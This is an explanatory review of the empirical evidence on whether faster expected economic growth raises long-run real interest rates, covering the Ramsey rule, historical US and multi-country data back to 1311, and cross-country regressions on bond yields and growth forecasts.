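# Expected economic growth and long-run real interest rates: the empirical evidence

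## Why would faster expected growth go with higher real interest rates?

Interest is the price of having money now instead of later. In standard economic theory, that price rises when people expect the economy to grow faster. If people expect to be richer in ten years, they want to save less today and firms want to borrow more, both of which push interest rates up. This idea is part of the models that central banks use to set policy. Economists also rely on it to value projects whose benefits are decades away, such as measures against global warming.

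### The terms

A bank that lends 100 dollars at 5% gets back 105 dollars a year later. The 5% is the nominal interest rate. What the 105 dollars will buy depends on prices, so economists work with the real interest rate, which is the nominal rate minus the inflation that people expect over the life of the loan. Barrett, Koch and colleagues (2023) point out in a chapter of the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* that savings earning 5% with 2% inflation buy the same as savings earning 3% with no inflation. The definition uses expected inflation because the borrower and lender agree on a rate before they know what inflation will be. If both expect 2% and inflation turns out to be 8%, the real rate they agreed on was still 3%, but the lender earns less in real terms than expected.

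Whether a given real rate is high or low depends on the state of the economy. In 1979 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised its nominal rate from about 10% to almost 14%. This put the real rate at about 5%, yet inflation kept rising. After the 2008 financial crisis it cut rates to around zero in both nominal and real terms, and inflation stayed low for much of the next decade. Economists explain such contrasts with a benchmark that moves over time, called the neutral, natural or equilibrium rate and written r*. *All the Stars We Cannot See* (Williams, 2025) defines it as the short-term real rate to expect when the economy is at full strength and inflation is stable, after booms and recessions have played out. Barrett and colleagues compare a real rate below r* to an accelerator and one above it to a brake.

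Nobody can observe r* directly. The concept is usually credited to the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, who wrote about it in 1898, but Obstfeld (2023), in *Natural and Neutral Real Interest Rates*, traces it back to the speeches of Henry Thornton. In the House of Commons debate on the Bullion Report of 1810, Thornton complained that the Bank of England was lending at 5% when merchants were paying more. Obstfeld uses "natural" for the long-run rate and "neutral" for the rate that would hold inflation steady today, while most other economists use the words interchangeably. The theory of growth and interest concerns the long-run rate.

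Trend growth is the average growth rate of an economy's output across booms and recessions. Expected growth is what households, firms and investors think growth will be over some future period. They may be wrong, but only expected growth can influence a loan agreed today.

### Saving and investment

Suppose households learn that their incomes will rise faster over the next ten years. They want to spend some of that future income now, so they save less or borrow. If everyone does this, demand exceeds what the economy can currently produce, and the real interest rate has to rise until enough people choose to postpone spending.

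*The AI Revolution and Monetary Policy* (Chicago Fed, 2026) simulates this in a model without capital investment, so the effect comes only from savers' behaviour. The simulation adds one percentage point a year to productivity growth for ten years. When households foresee the whole surge, the neutral rate rises, and a central bank that follows it raises its nominal rate by about half a point. When the same surge surprises households in every period, the neutral rate does not change, and the central bank cuts its nominal rate by about three quarters of a point because higher productivity lowers inflation. Fast growth that nobody expected is therefore weak evidence for or against the theory.

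The simulations give much the same result when about a third of households live hand to mouth, because the interest rate depends only on the choices of people who are able to save. The Chicago Fed economists ran this version after Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor, raised the point at an earlier presentation that many households cannot borrow against future income.

The other channel is firms' demand for capital. Better technology raises the marginal product of capital, which is the extra output from one more machine or server. Firms then seek more funds to buy equipment, and savers will not lend at the old rate if they could earn more by investing in productive capital themselves. Conversely, Williams explains that slower growth of population and productivity reduces demand for investment, because a slow-growing economy needs less new capital.

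In a closed economy, saving must equal investment, and the real interest rate adjusts to make them equal. Faster expected growth reduces the supply of saving at any given rate and increases the demand for it, and both effects raise the rate. Jefferson (2026), in *Economic Outlook and Supply-Side (Dis)Inflation Dynamics*, describes the same two effects and expects a persistent rise in productivity growth to raise the neutral rate "at least temporarily".

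It matters whether the faster growth is persistent. Musalem (2026), in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, contrasts lasting faster growth with a one-off jump in productivity that people expect to fade. After such a jump, the economy is richer today than it will be later, so households save part of the windfall and the neutral rate falls.

### The Ramsey rule

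Economists usually condense the saving side into one line. According to *Ramsey Rule with Progressive Utility in Long Term Yield Curves Modeling* (2014), it goes back to a paper that Frank Ramsey published in 1928, which tied interest rates to marginal utility, the value that people put on one more unit of consumption:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate over some period, and g is the expected growth rate of consumption per person over the same period. Impatience, ρ (rho), is the extra return people would want for waiting a year even if they expected to be no richer. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution, σ (sigma), measures how readily people shift consumption between years when the real rate changes.

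Someone who lends a dollar gives up a dollar's worth of consumption now and gets back 1 + r dollars' worth in a year. Next year's dollar is worth less to the lender, partly because the lender is impatient and partly because the lender will be richer by then, so an extra dollar will matter less. The interest rate has to make up for both. If σ = 1, consumption growth of 2% makes an extra dollar about 2% less valuable, so a lender whose impatience is 1% wants a rate of about 3%.

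In an ordinary case, then, with ρ = 1%, σ = 1 and growth of 1% per person, the real rate is 2%. If expected growth rises to 2%, the rate rises to 3%. Other values of σ give other answers:

| σ | Real rate if g = 1% | Real rate if g = 2% | Rise in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 5% | 2 points |
| 1 | 2% | 3% | 1 point |
| 2 | 1.5% | 2% | 0.5 points |

The predicted effect of one more percentage point of growth on the real interest rate is 1/σ points, so it is largest when σ is small. People with a small σ dislike uneven consumption. If they know they will be rich later, they badly want to spend some of that wealth now, and only a high interest rate will stop them. Economists disagree about the size of σ. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) puts the usual range at 0.2 to 2, which allows an effect of between 0.5 and 5 points.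 The formula puts no upper limit on the real rate. The same paper applies it to growth of 30% a year and gets a real rate of 31%.

The rule predicts real rates that are too high. Hamilton, Harris and colleagues (2015), in *The Equilibrium Real Funds Rate*, consider impatience of 4% and growth of 2% to be conventional figures. With these, the rule gives a safe real rate of 6%, implausibly far above what governments pay. Economists call this the risk-free rate puzzle.

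The slope does not depend heavily on the simplifying assumption that one typical household stands for everybody. Chow and colleagues go through the main alternatives. If households also face risks to their own income that they cannot insure, and those risks do not rise and fall with the economy, they save more as a precaution. This lowers the real rate at every growth rate, but one more point of growth still adds 1/σ points to it. The slope is also 1/σ in a basic model where older and younger generations overlap.

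They also describe two cases in which the link breaks. If people care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', growth that lifts everyone equally leaves an extra dollar as valuable as before, so nobody has a reason to save less. The same happens if a steady supply of new goods keeps extra money as desirable as ever. Both assumptions are extreme in their pure form. Milder versions would weaken the effect of growth on the rate but not change its direction.

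Uncertainty changes the formula more seriously. When growth varies around an average g with variance Var (and its logarithm follows the usual bell curve), the rule becomes

r = ρ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²)

The new term is negative because an extra dollar is worth most in bad years. A wider spread of outcomes makes the bad years worse and the good years better, but people give more weight to the bad years, so they save as a precaution and accept a lower return on safe assets.

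In normal times the uncertainty term is small. With σ = 1, impatience of 1%, average growth of 1% and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 2 percentage points, it takes off only 0.02 points and leaves a real rate of 1.98%. If average growth doubled to 2% but the standard deviation rose to 15 points, so that a 13% fall in consumption would be no great surprise, the term would take off about 1.1 points and the real rate would be slightly lower than before, at 1.9%. With σ = 0.5, a standard deviation of just over 10 points would be enough to offset the doubling of growth. No rich country in peacetime has an outlook that uncertain. But an outlook that combines a possible boom with a possible disaster might come close, and then a flat real rate would not mean that investors expect no growth.

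### Why only the long run tests the theory

Over a few years, the relation between growth and real rates can easily be negative, because high real rates weaken growth. When a central bank raises its nominal rate, the real rate also rises because prices and wages take time to adjust. Households and firms then put off spending, and output falls. If prices and wages adjusted at once, inflation would rise with the nominal rate and the real rate would not change.

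Short-term real interest rates can rise sharply for reasons that have little to do with long-run growth prospects, as they did in Britain in 1990. Obstfeld traces that rise partly to Britain's decision to join the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, which tied the pound to the German mark just as Germany was spending heavily on reunification.

The Ramsey rule still holds in such an episode. Consumption drops as soon as the rate rises and then grows faster than usual from its low base, so a high rate does go with fast growth afterward. Anyone who compares this year's rate with this year's growth will miss this later growth and find a negative relation. Chow and colleagues argue that real rates that are too high cause low growth in the short run, while high growth causes high real rates in the long run.

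There are two common ways around the problem. Hamilton and colleagues average both growth and short-term real rates over whole business cycles or over ten years, which should cancel out most of the effect of what central banks do in any one year. This leaves a small sample, since a century contains only ten separate decades. Others use the real yield on bonds with maturities of ten years or longer. Monetary policy probably has less influence on these yields, though Obstfeld warns that they too can differ considerably from the neutral rate.

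### What the data should look like

If the theory is right, a regression of real rates on expected growth should give a positive slope. The usual range for σ implies a slope between 0.5 and 5, meaning that the real rate rises by 0.5 to 5 percentage points for each additional percentage point of expected growth. A slope of 0.1 would have the right sign, but under the Ramsey rule it would require a σ of 10, far above what economists normally assume.

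A ten-year real rate should reflect the growth people expect over the same ten years, and last year's growth matters only if it changed those expectations. In the simple version of the theory, news of a boom that starts fifteen years from now should raise the twenty-year rate and leave the ten-year rate roughly unchanged.

Growth should be measured per person. A country whose output grows by 3% a year while its population grows by 2% has the same growth per person as a country whose output grows by 1% with a constant population, so the predicted real interest rate is the same for both. Population can still affect interest rates in other ways, as it does in models with overlapping generations.

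Finally, where capital moves freely, the real rate depends on world growth. If foreign growth rises, returns abroad rise, and domestic savers will not lend at home for less. If a country makes up 2% of the world economy and its expected growth rises by one percentage point, expected world growth rises by 0.02 points, and with σ = 1 the real rate rises by the same amount in every country. A comparison across many such countries would find almost no relationship between expected growth and real rates, even if the Ramsey rule were exactly true. Real economies lie between this case and a closed economy. Hamilton and colleagues cite a model in which the neutral rate depends on a weighted sum of growth at home and abroad. Obstfeld finds that real rates in emerging economies moved with those in rich countries until about 2010 and then diverged, which suggests that capital still faces barriers between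 countries.

### Slope and explained share

Two questions about the evidence are easy to run together. One is whether the slope is positive. The other is how much of the movement in real rates growth accounts for, which statisticians measure by the explained share, or R². The answers can be very different. Imagine four decades in which the real rate equals 1% plus expected growth plus the effect of everything else, such as ageing or government borrowing:

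| Decade | Expected growth | Everything else | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | +2 points | 4% |
| B | 2% | +2 points | 5% |
| C | 1% | −2 points | 0% |
| D | 2% | −2 points | 1% |

The average real rate is 2% in the slow decades and 3% in the fast ones, so the slope is 1, as the Ramsey rule predicts with σ = 1. Yet growth explains only about 6% of the variation in the real rate. Between decades B and C, the rate fell by five percentage points, and slower growth accounted for one of those points. Conversely, if each point of growth added only a quarter of a point to the real rate and nothing else affecting the rate changed, the slope would be 0.25 and growth would explain all of the variation.

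Rachel and Smith, in *Are Low Rates Here to Stay*, treat expected world growth as a main determinant of the neutral rate, but they find it hard to attribute much, if any, of the fall in world real rates before the 2008 crisis to growth.

A low explained share also makes the slope itself hard to measure. Suppose the other influences had happened to add two points to real rates in both slow decades and subtract two in both fast ones. Real rates would then have been 4% in the slow decades and 1% in the fast ones, and the measured slope would be −3, although the true effect of growth is still +1. With only a handful of decades, such a coincidence is quite likely. The low share also limits what investors can infer from bond markets. An investor convinced that growth was about to double could reasonably expect real rates to rise, other things equal, but one who saw real rates rise by a point could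 not conclude much about growth without first ruling out the other influences in the third column.

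## Have real rates been higher in periods of faster growth?

Historical data give little support to the theory that faster expected growth raises real rates. In the United States since 1869, whether real rates were higher or lower in periods of faster growth depends on which few years a researcher includes. Across 19 countries since 1870, the relation does not hold consistently. Over seven centuries, it is the opposite of what the theory predicts, since growth rose sharply with the industrial revolution while real rates kept falling. But these studies have serious weaknesses, and their results don't rule out a modest effect of expected growth.

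### American business cycles since 1869

Hamilton and colleagues had to construct their real rates because there were no surveys of Americans' inflation expectations in 1890. For each year, they used the previous thirty years of data to estimate how one year's inflation predicted the next year's, then used that relationship to forecast inflation. They subtracted this forecast from a short-term nominal rate. Up to 1913 that was the rate on commercial paper (short-term company debt), then the rate at which the Federal Reserve lent to banks, and from 1954 the federal funds rate, at which banks lend to each other overnight.

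They then averaged the real rate and GDP growth from each business-cycle peak to the next and calculated the correlation between the two sets of averages. A correlation of +1 means that two series always move in step, −1 means that they always move in opposite directions, and its square is the explained share. Across 29 cycles the correlation was +0.23, so growth explained about 5% of the variation in real rates, a figure that Hamilton gives in a blog post, Econbrowser's *What is the new normal for the real interest rate?* (2015). Leaving out two of the 29 cycles reverses the sign, and the other ways of cutting the data are just as fragile:

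| US data | Correlation | Years left out | Correlation without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 business cycles, annual data | +0.23 | Cycles ending in 1920 and 1948 | −0.23 |
| 7 business cycles, quarterly data | −0.40 | Cycle ending in 1981 | +0.32 |
| Ten-year averages, annual data | −0.25 | 1930–1950 | +0.31 |
| Ten-year averages, postwar quarterly data | +0.39 | Years after 2007 | −0.19 |

The two cycles behind the positive figure in the first row each followed a world war. The government cancelled its war orders, output stagnated or fell, and prices jumped, but interest rates did not rise with them. Until 1951 the Federal Reserve capped the yield on three-month Treasury bills at as little as 3/8% and on long-term bonds at 2.5%, although inflation at times reached 25%. Low growth therefore coincided with very low real rates, as the theory predicts, but for reasons unrelated to savers' expectations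 of the future. During the wars themselves, real rates were far below zero while output boomed, which makes the correlation more negative. So does the Depression, when output collapsed and falling prices made real rates high.

Hamilton and colleagues chose which years to drop after looking at the plots. They admit that a reader who already believes the theory could defend the samples that give a positive correlation, but argue that the data alone would not persuade anyone else. Chance could easily produce all of these correlations. With 29 independent cycles, a correlation normally has to be larger than about 0.37 in either direction to be statistically distinguishable from zero, and with seven cycles, larger than about 0.75. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that other influences dominate real rates, and that nobody should count on slower growth to lower the neutral rate within a decade or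 over one or two business cycles.

The question also matters to the US Social Security Administration because its trust fund earns interest on government bonds. A long spell of slow growth would do less damage if interest rates tended to be high at the same time. *Uncovering the Relationship between Real Interest Rates and Economic Growth* (Hansen and Seshadri, 2013), funded by a grant from the agency, estimates the long-run correlation between the two, meaning the correlation between their averages over very long spans. It uses long-term government bond rates from 1901 to 2011 and measures growth by productivity, real wages and, from 1930, GDP.

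Two statistical methods, each applied to three measures, gave six estimates. All were negative, ranging from −0.09 to −0.32 and averaging −0.20. Taken literally, they imply that real rates are 0.67 percentage points lower when productivity growth is one point higher, and 0.36 points lower when GDP growth is one point higher. But the estimates are very uncertain, and all six 90% confidence intervals include zero.

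The intervals count against a large effect of growth on real rates, but they are compatible with an effect at the bottom of the range that economists usually assume. Given how much the two series vary, if the real rate rose by one percentage point for each point of productivity growth, their correlation would be 0.30, well above the upper ends of the productivity intervals, 0.17 and 0.18. If it rose by half a point, the correlation would be 0.15, just inside both intervals.

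However, Hansen and Seshadri subtract actual rather than expected inflation, so unexpected inflation lowers the real rates in their data. Their results for shorter periods are also unstable. One estimate for productivity since 1952 changes from −0.44 to +0.16 when they allow for the unusually high rates of the 1980s. *Productivity Growth and Real Interest Rates in the Long Run* (Lunsford, 2017) also finds a negative correlation for the United States from 1914 to 2016, but one near zero since the Second World War.

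### Nineteen countries and the case for monetary regimes

The United States might be an odd case. *Why so low for so long?* (Borio, Disyatat and colleagues, 2017), a Bank for International Settlements study, covers 19 advanced economies from 1870 to 2016. It uses ten-year government bond yields and again estimates expected inflation from past inflation.

The median real rate across countries was fairly high and stable up to the First World War. It fell after the Great Depression, recovered slowly from the early 1950s, dipped during the inflation of the 1970s, peaked in the early to mid-1980s and then declined for three decades. The correlation between median GDP growth and the median real rate has been −0.28 since 1870 but +0.37 since 1985. Most of the literature looks only at the recent decades, when the correlation appears to support the theory.

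The authors then ran regressions on all the countries together. They estimate that one more percentage point of annual growth was associated with a change in the real rate of −0.09 points over the whole sample, +0.01 before 1914, −0.08 between the wars, +0.02 from 1950 to 1979 and +0.09 since 1980. Even the largest estimate is far below the 0.5 to 5 points that the Ramsey rule implies.

They also separated the growth of the world economy, which should matter most when capital moves freely, from each country's deviation from it. World growth had a positive effect of between 0.14 and 0.21 in every postwar period, while national deviations had almost none. This gives slightly more support for a link between growth and real rates, but the effect was largest from 1950 to 1979, when governments restricted capital flows most tightly, and absent before 1914, when capital moved freely.

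Borio and colleagues suspect that many of the relations found in recent data only reflect trends that happen to coincide. Life expectancy, for example, has risen throughout the sample, so it will seem to explain any long decline in real rates. When they added a simple time trend to their regressions, most of the supposed influences lost statistical significance or changed sign.

They attribute shifts in real rates to changes in the monetary system, from the gold standard to the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates after the Second World War, and then to inflation targeting. Under the gold standard, real rates barely moved even though growth and demographics varied a good deal. Individual countries' rates also followed those of whichever country dominated world finance much more closely than they followed worldwide saving and investment. Seoane (2020), in *The real interest rates across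 monetary policy regimes*, reaches a compatible result with monthly US data, finding a stable long-run relation between the real rate, the policy rate and the growth of industrial production only after Bretton Woods ended in the early 1970s.

This explanation conflicts with the standard view that a central bank can move real rates only until prices adjust, but some of the US record supports the explanation. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the real federal funds rate averaged 0.3% from 1971 to 1977, when policy was loose and inflation kept surprising investors, and 4.1% from 1980 to 1998, when the Federal Reserve was forcing inflation down. US growth did not increase by anywhere near four percentage points between the two periods.

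But there have been only about five monetary regimes since 1870, and each new one arrived together with wars, capital controls or financial deregulation, so the monetary explanation rests on few cases too. It may also be compatible with the theory that faster growth raises real rates. Most rich countries grew fastest in the 1950s and 1960s, when governments were holding interest rates down with ceilings on deposit rates and rules that required banks and pension funds to buy government debt. Those policies could have hidden a real effect of growth in the data.

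### The industrial revolution

The industrial revolution brought the largest change in growth on record. Before it, output per person in Europe hardly grew from one generation to the next. By the late nineteenth century, growth of about 1% a year was normal. If growth has a strong effect on real rates, the effect should be visible over this period.

*Long-Run Trends in Long-Maturity Real Rates, 1311-2022* (Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing, 2022; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2024) uses interest rates on government debt with an average maturity of a little over ten years. Schmelzing gathered the rates from archives and printed sources for Italy, Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, France, Spain, the United States and Japan. He left out loans that rulers had forced on their subjects, often at 0%. The paper estimates expected inflation as a weighted average of inflation over the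 previous seven years, with the most weight on the most recent years.

They find that the real rate has fallen by about 1.7 percentage points per century since the early 1300s. A typical departure from this trend shrank by half within one to three years. The first, second and fourth columns of figures below are their averages, and the other two are calculated from these by subtraction.

| Period | Output growth | Population growth | Growth per person | Real rate | Real rate minus growth per person |
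|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1318–1500 | 0.14% | −0.17% | 0.31% | 11.17% | 10.9 |
| 1500–1800 | 0.48% | 0.29% | 0.19% | 5.87% | 5.7 |
| 1800–1914 | 2.08% | 1.03% | 1.05% | 3.67% | 2.6 |
| 1914–2021 | 2.99% | 0.81% | 2.18% | 1.14% | −1.0 |

Growth per person was about two percentage points higher in 1914–2021 than in 1500–1800. If σ = 1, this should have raised the real rate by about two points. The rate fell by 4.7 points instead, so other influences would need to have lowered it by about 6.7 points.

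The comparison is weaker evidence against the idea that faster growth raises real rates than it looks, because more than half of the total fall came before the industrial revolution. Real rates dropped by over five points between the first two periods, when growth per person was close to zero in both. Something other than growth was lowering them, and it may well have continued afterwards. If growth had been pushing rates up against this trend, the fall should have slowed when growth took off. Measured between the midpoints of the periods, it did slow at first, from about 2.2 points a century going into the early modern period to 1.1 going into the nineteenth century. It then sped up to 2.3 in the twentieth, when growth was fastest, though the inflation of the wars and the 1970s lowered the twentieth-century average real rate. *The Real Interest Rate Decline in Long Historical Perspective*,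 an NBER summary of the study, notes that the last 150 years on their own show no downward trend.

The other influence may be a declining risk of default. If lenders expect to lose 4% a year on average because kings stop paying, they will demand about 8% to earn 4%. Medieval and early modern rulers defaulted often, and Spain, France and the Dutch States General all did so in 1557. Hamilton and colleagues note that in later periods, too, most countries defaulted on foreign debt at some stage while they were still developing. Rogoff and colleagues also mention that rulers debased their coinage less often over time, and that government bonds became easier to sell.

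It is unclear how much of the fall was due to default risk. Buyers considered this debt fairly safe. Dutch households moved their savings into long-term annuities during plagues and wars, which suggests that they thought annuities were safer than livestock or houses. Some of it could also be sold without difficulty. In 1434, trading in Venetian government debt amounted to more than a quarter of the city's annual output.

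Declining impatience might also help explain the fall in real rates. Rogoff and colleagues cite a model by Stefanski and Trew in which patient families have more children, so patience spreads through the population over many generations. Longer lives might have a similar effect, because people who expect to die soon have less reason to save. A 20-year-old American man could expect to live to 58 in 1850 and to 76 in 2000. But Rogoff and colleagues point out that life expectancy at birth in the rich countries shows no clear trend before the mid-nineteenth century, and most of the fall in real rates had already happened by then. The lifespans of European elites fit the timing of the fall a little better, because they jumped around 1400 and 1650.

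The last column of the table gives the rate of impatience that the Ramsey rule requires if σ = 1 and only growth and impatience affect real rates. Impatience would have to fall from about 11% a year in the late Middle Ages to 2.6% in the nineteenth century, and then to −1% in the twentieth, when people would have to value next year's consumption above this year's. This is hard to believe, so for the last century, at least, the explanation has to include something else, such as capped interest rates or inflation that bondholders did not foresee.

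Expectations also complicate the test. A saver in 1780 had never seen sustained growth and had little reason to predict it, so the theory does not require real rates to have risen at the start of the industrial revolution. By 1880 savers had lived with growth for decades, so low expectations are a much weaker explanation for why real rates had not risen. The industrial revolution therefore shows that other influences on real rates can outweigh a two-point rise in growth over the centuries, but not that growth had no effect.

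### The American productivity boom of the 1990s

The episode most favourable to the theory is the late 1990s in the United States. Growth in output per hour, measured over five years, reached 3% a year, compared with about 2% over the previous two decades, and real rates rose at the same time. In February 1994 investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise its rate by about one percentage point over two years, but it raised the rate by three points in thirteen months. Hamilton and colleagues estimate that the real federal funds rate averaged 2.9% over the business cycle that ended in 2001 and stood at 4.7% near the cycle's end.

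The timing is consistent with expected growth raising the neutral rate. Few people foresaw the boom, so the rate should have risen only once they came to expect faster growth, and official estimates of the economy's potential growth did rise during these years.

Monetary policy could also explain the rise in real rates during the 1990s, since central banks usually raise rates late in an expansion, when unemployment is low and inflation threatens. The same thing happened in the next cycle, when the real rate averaged 0.5% but peaked at 3.1%. Hamilton and colleagues' averages also imply a real rate of about 5% for most of the 1980s, so real rates were lower in the cycle with the productivity boom than in the one before it. They believe that the fight against inflation had pushed rates above their long-run level in the 1980s, which is plausible. Still, the comparison with the 1980s counts against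 the theory, even though the rise in rates within the 1990s supports it.

### How much could bad measurement explain?

Chow and colleagues think that much of this literature measures real rates badly. They mainly object that it infers expected inflation from past inflation, while investors look ahead. In September 2023 US inflation was 3.7% and falling fast. A simple statistical rule would have forecast 3.7% for the next year, but professional forecasters expected 2.7%. The rule would have put the real rate a percentage point too low.

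Chow and colleagues also object that historical bond yields include compensation for the risk of default. For instance, Schmelzing's series rises sharply during the Napoleonic wars. They suspect it rose because lenders feared governments would not repay, and that the return on a truly safe loan did not rise nearly as much.

Both criticisms are right, but errors in the real rate bias the estimated effect of growth toward zero only if they are correlated with growth, so that measured real rates are too low when growth is fast or too high when it is slow. Random errors only make the estimate less precise. Correlated errors probably did occur between 1914 and 1950. In a wartime boom, past inflation was high, and people may have expected it to fall once peace came. In the Depression, past inflation was negative, and people may not have expected prices to keep falling. When Hamilton and colleagues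 leave out 1930–1950, their ten-year correlation becomes positive, at +0.31.

The gold standard period provides a test of this argument. Inflation then showed little persistence from year to year, so investors had little to predict, and changes in nominal rates were close to changes in real rates. If poor estimates of expected inflation were the main problem, the effect of growth should be clear in these years, but Borio and colleagues find a slope of 0.01. They also tried a different method of estimating expected inflation for the whole period, and Rogoff and colleagues tried two, but neither paper's main conclusions changed. Default risk is a stronger objection, at least for the centuries before 1800.

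A bigger problem is that most of these studies use actual growth in place of expected growth. Suppose that the true slope is 1, that expected growth typically varies by half a percentage point around its average, and that growth in any one year typically misses expectations by four points. Only about 1.5% of the variation in annual growth would reflect expectations, so a regression on annual growth would find a slope of about 0.015 instead of 1. That is very close to the slope Borio and colleagues find for the gold standard period. Using ten-year averages would remove much of the noise, but the slope would still be only about 0.14 if the surprises are independent from year to year.

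Borio and colleagues reply that mismeasurement should make estimates insignificant, whereas many of theirs switch from significantly positive to significantly negative. This is a good argument that random error is not the only cause. However, high real rates depress output in the short run, which is an obvious source of negative estimates for growth. This reverse effect and the noise in realised growth could together account for most of the null result in the annual regressions, but they explain much less of the fall in real rates over seven centuries.

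### Why centuries of data contain so little information

Seven hundred years of annual figures contain less evidence than their length suggests, because trend growth changes slowly and the amount of evidence depends on how many times it has changed. Collecting the data more often does not help, because monthly figures for a decade in which trend growth stayed at 2% still show only what real rates were when trend growth was 2%.

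After filtering out movements that last a century or less, Rogoff and colleagues found a correlation of −0.45 between growth and real rates. Seven centuries of data contain only seven separate periods of that length, and the 90% confidence interval runs from −0.85 to +0.10, which includes zero. Shorter movements are far more numerous, but they mostly reflect wars, harvests and financial crises rather than changes in trend growth.

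Trends also make the correlation harder to interpret. Growth has risen over the centuries while real rates have fallen, so their correlation would be strongly negative even if neither affected the other. The number of books in Europe's libraries has also risen, and it would show the same negative correlation with real rates.

Overlapping averages create a similar illusion. The ten-year average that ends in 1975 shares nine of its ten years with the one that ends in 1976, so a chart with fifty points may contain only about five separate decades. Chow and colleagues give this warning about their own charts, which compare yields on inflation-linked bonds with growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Britain's twenty-year yields start in 1986, so with growth data up to 2022 there are 17 yearly points but fewer than two non-overlapping twenty-year periods.

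## Do countries with higher growth forecasts have higher real rates?

Countries with higher growth forecasts tend to have higher real interest rates, but the tendency is modest. Growth forecasts account for about a quarter of the variation in real rates in the most favourable sample and almost none in the largest. So far, the evidence shows only a correlation.

Comparing countries provides more cases than historical studies of one country, which cover only a few separate decades. For recent years, economists can also measure expected growth with surveys of forecasters instead of using the growth that later occurred. But because countries lend to one another, twenty countries don't provide twenty independent tests of how growth affects interest rates.

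### Averages for twenty rich countries

Hamilton and colleagues compare average GDP growth with the average short-term real rate in members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. They begin with the decade to mid-2014 and then extend the period back to cover twenty, thirty and more than forty years, losing countries without older data along the way. The correlation is positive in all four samples:

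| Period | Countries | Correlation | Without Australia and South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2014 | 20 | 0.23 | −0.20 |
| 1994–2014 | 18 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| 1984–2014 | 15 | 0.42 | −0.02 |
| 1971–2014 | 13 | 0.36 | 0.19 |

The last column is calculated from their country averages. South Korea has no data for the two longest periods, so Australia is the only difference in those periods.

Hamilton and colleagues point out that the correlation for 1984–2014 turns negative without Australia, which had both the fastest growth (3.3% a year) and the highest real rate (3.8%). The correlation without Australia is −0.02, which is effectively zero. The correlation for 1994–2014 is much stronger, at 0.63, and is the only one of the four that would rarely arise by chance. But it depends on Australia and South Korea, and there is almost no relation among the other sixteen countries. Over those two decades,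 for example, the United States grew by 2.5% a year and Italy by 0.7%, yet both had an average real rate of about 1%.

The euro makes this comparison less informative. Ten of the twenty countries used the currency throughout 2004–2014, so they had the same short-term nominal rate, and their real rates could differ only because their inflation did. A boom in one member country tends to raise its inflation above its neighbours', which lowers its real rate, whereas the theory predicts a higher one. Germany and Ireland had nearly the same average growth over the decade (1.2% and 1.3%), but their real rates averaged 1.0% and −0.1%.

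Long-term rates and growth forecasts would make a better test than short-term rates and actual growth.

### Ten-year yields and ten-year forecasts

Chow and colleagues offer the strongest evidence that expected growth and real rates go together. They compare two measures of the ten-year real rate with ten-year forecasts of growth in GDP and household consumption. Consensus Economics collects these forecasts from professional forecasters in 89 countries, twice a year until 2014 and every quarter since.

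One measure of real rates is the yield on inflation-linked bonds, which requires no estimate of expected inflation. The data begin in 1985 for Britain, 1991 for Canada, 1995 for Australia and 1999 for the United States. Ten more countries, including Japan, France, Brazil and South Africa, have shorter series. These yields are imperfect measures because they include a term premium, and because investors want a slightly higher yield for holding linked bonds, which are harder to sell than ordinary government bonds.

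The other measure is the yield on an ordinary ten-year bond minus the inflation the forecasters expect over the same ten years. It covers many more countries and avoids the backward-looking inflation estimates that weaken the historical studies.

Chow and colleagues remove the extra interest that lenders charge for default risk by using the prices of credit default swaps, which are contracts that insure a lender against default. They have these prices for 62 countries. They also drop observations where forecast GDP growth moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, or where the real rate moved by more than three percentage points, because yields and default insurance are hard to match up in a crisis.

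Their November 2023 draft contains sixteen estimates of the slope. Four compare the levels of the real rate and forecast growth, and the other twelve compare changes in both between surveys, over two years and over five years.

| Comparison | Linked bonds, GDP | Linked bonds, consumption | Nominal bonds, GDP | Nominal bonds, consumption | Explained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1% to 27% |
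| Changes between surveys | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 1% to 6% |
| Changes over two years | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 1% to 5% |
| Changes over five years | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 3% to 10% |

All sixteen slopes are positive, and all but one are statistically significant at the 5% level by the paper's own standard errors. For inflation-linked bonds in levels, forecast GDP growth explains 21% of the variation in real rates, and forecast consumption growth explains 27%. In the nominal sample, which has four to five times as many observations, forecast growth explains 1%.

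The twelve slopes estimated in changes average 0.53. Under the Ramsey rule, that corresponds to a σ of about 1.9, just inside the range economists normally assume. The slope of 0.19 in the nominal sample would correspond to a σ of more than 5.

Chow and colleagues, with good reason, trust the changes more than the levels. If a country's real rate is always too high in the data, perhaps because its bonds are hard to sell, the error distorts comparisons with other countries but not with the country's own rate two years earlier. But forecasters revise their ten-year growth forecasts slowly and by small amounts, so errors in the forecasts make up a larger part of a revision than of the forecast itself. These errors push the estimated slope toward zero.

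### Why is the slope smaller in the larger sample?

The draft attributes the low slope in the nominal sample to poor measurement. That sample includes a larger share of emerging economies, where expected inflation and default risk are large and uncertain parts of the interest rate. Poor measurement explains why growth accounts for so little of the variation in rates, but it doesn't explain the low slope, because measurement errors would flatten the slope only if they were correlated with the growth forecasts.

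The adjustment for default may produce errors of that kind. Suppose that insuring a government's debt costs 1% a year. Chow and colleagues assume that lenders get back 60% of their money after a default, which implies a chance of default of roughly 2.5% a year. They subtract this 2.5% from the yield, but lenders lose only 40% of their money in a default, so the expected loss is 40% of 2.5%, or 1% a year. The adjustment is about two and a half times as large as it should be.

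That may be one reason why the fitted lines are so low. For a country with forecast GDP growth of 2%, the linked-bond line gives a real rate of −0.9%. If risky borrowers are often emerging economies with high growth forecasts, the adjustment also lowers real rates most where forecast growth is highest, which makes the estimated slope in levels too small.

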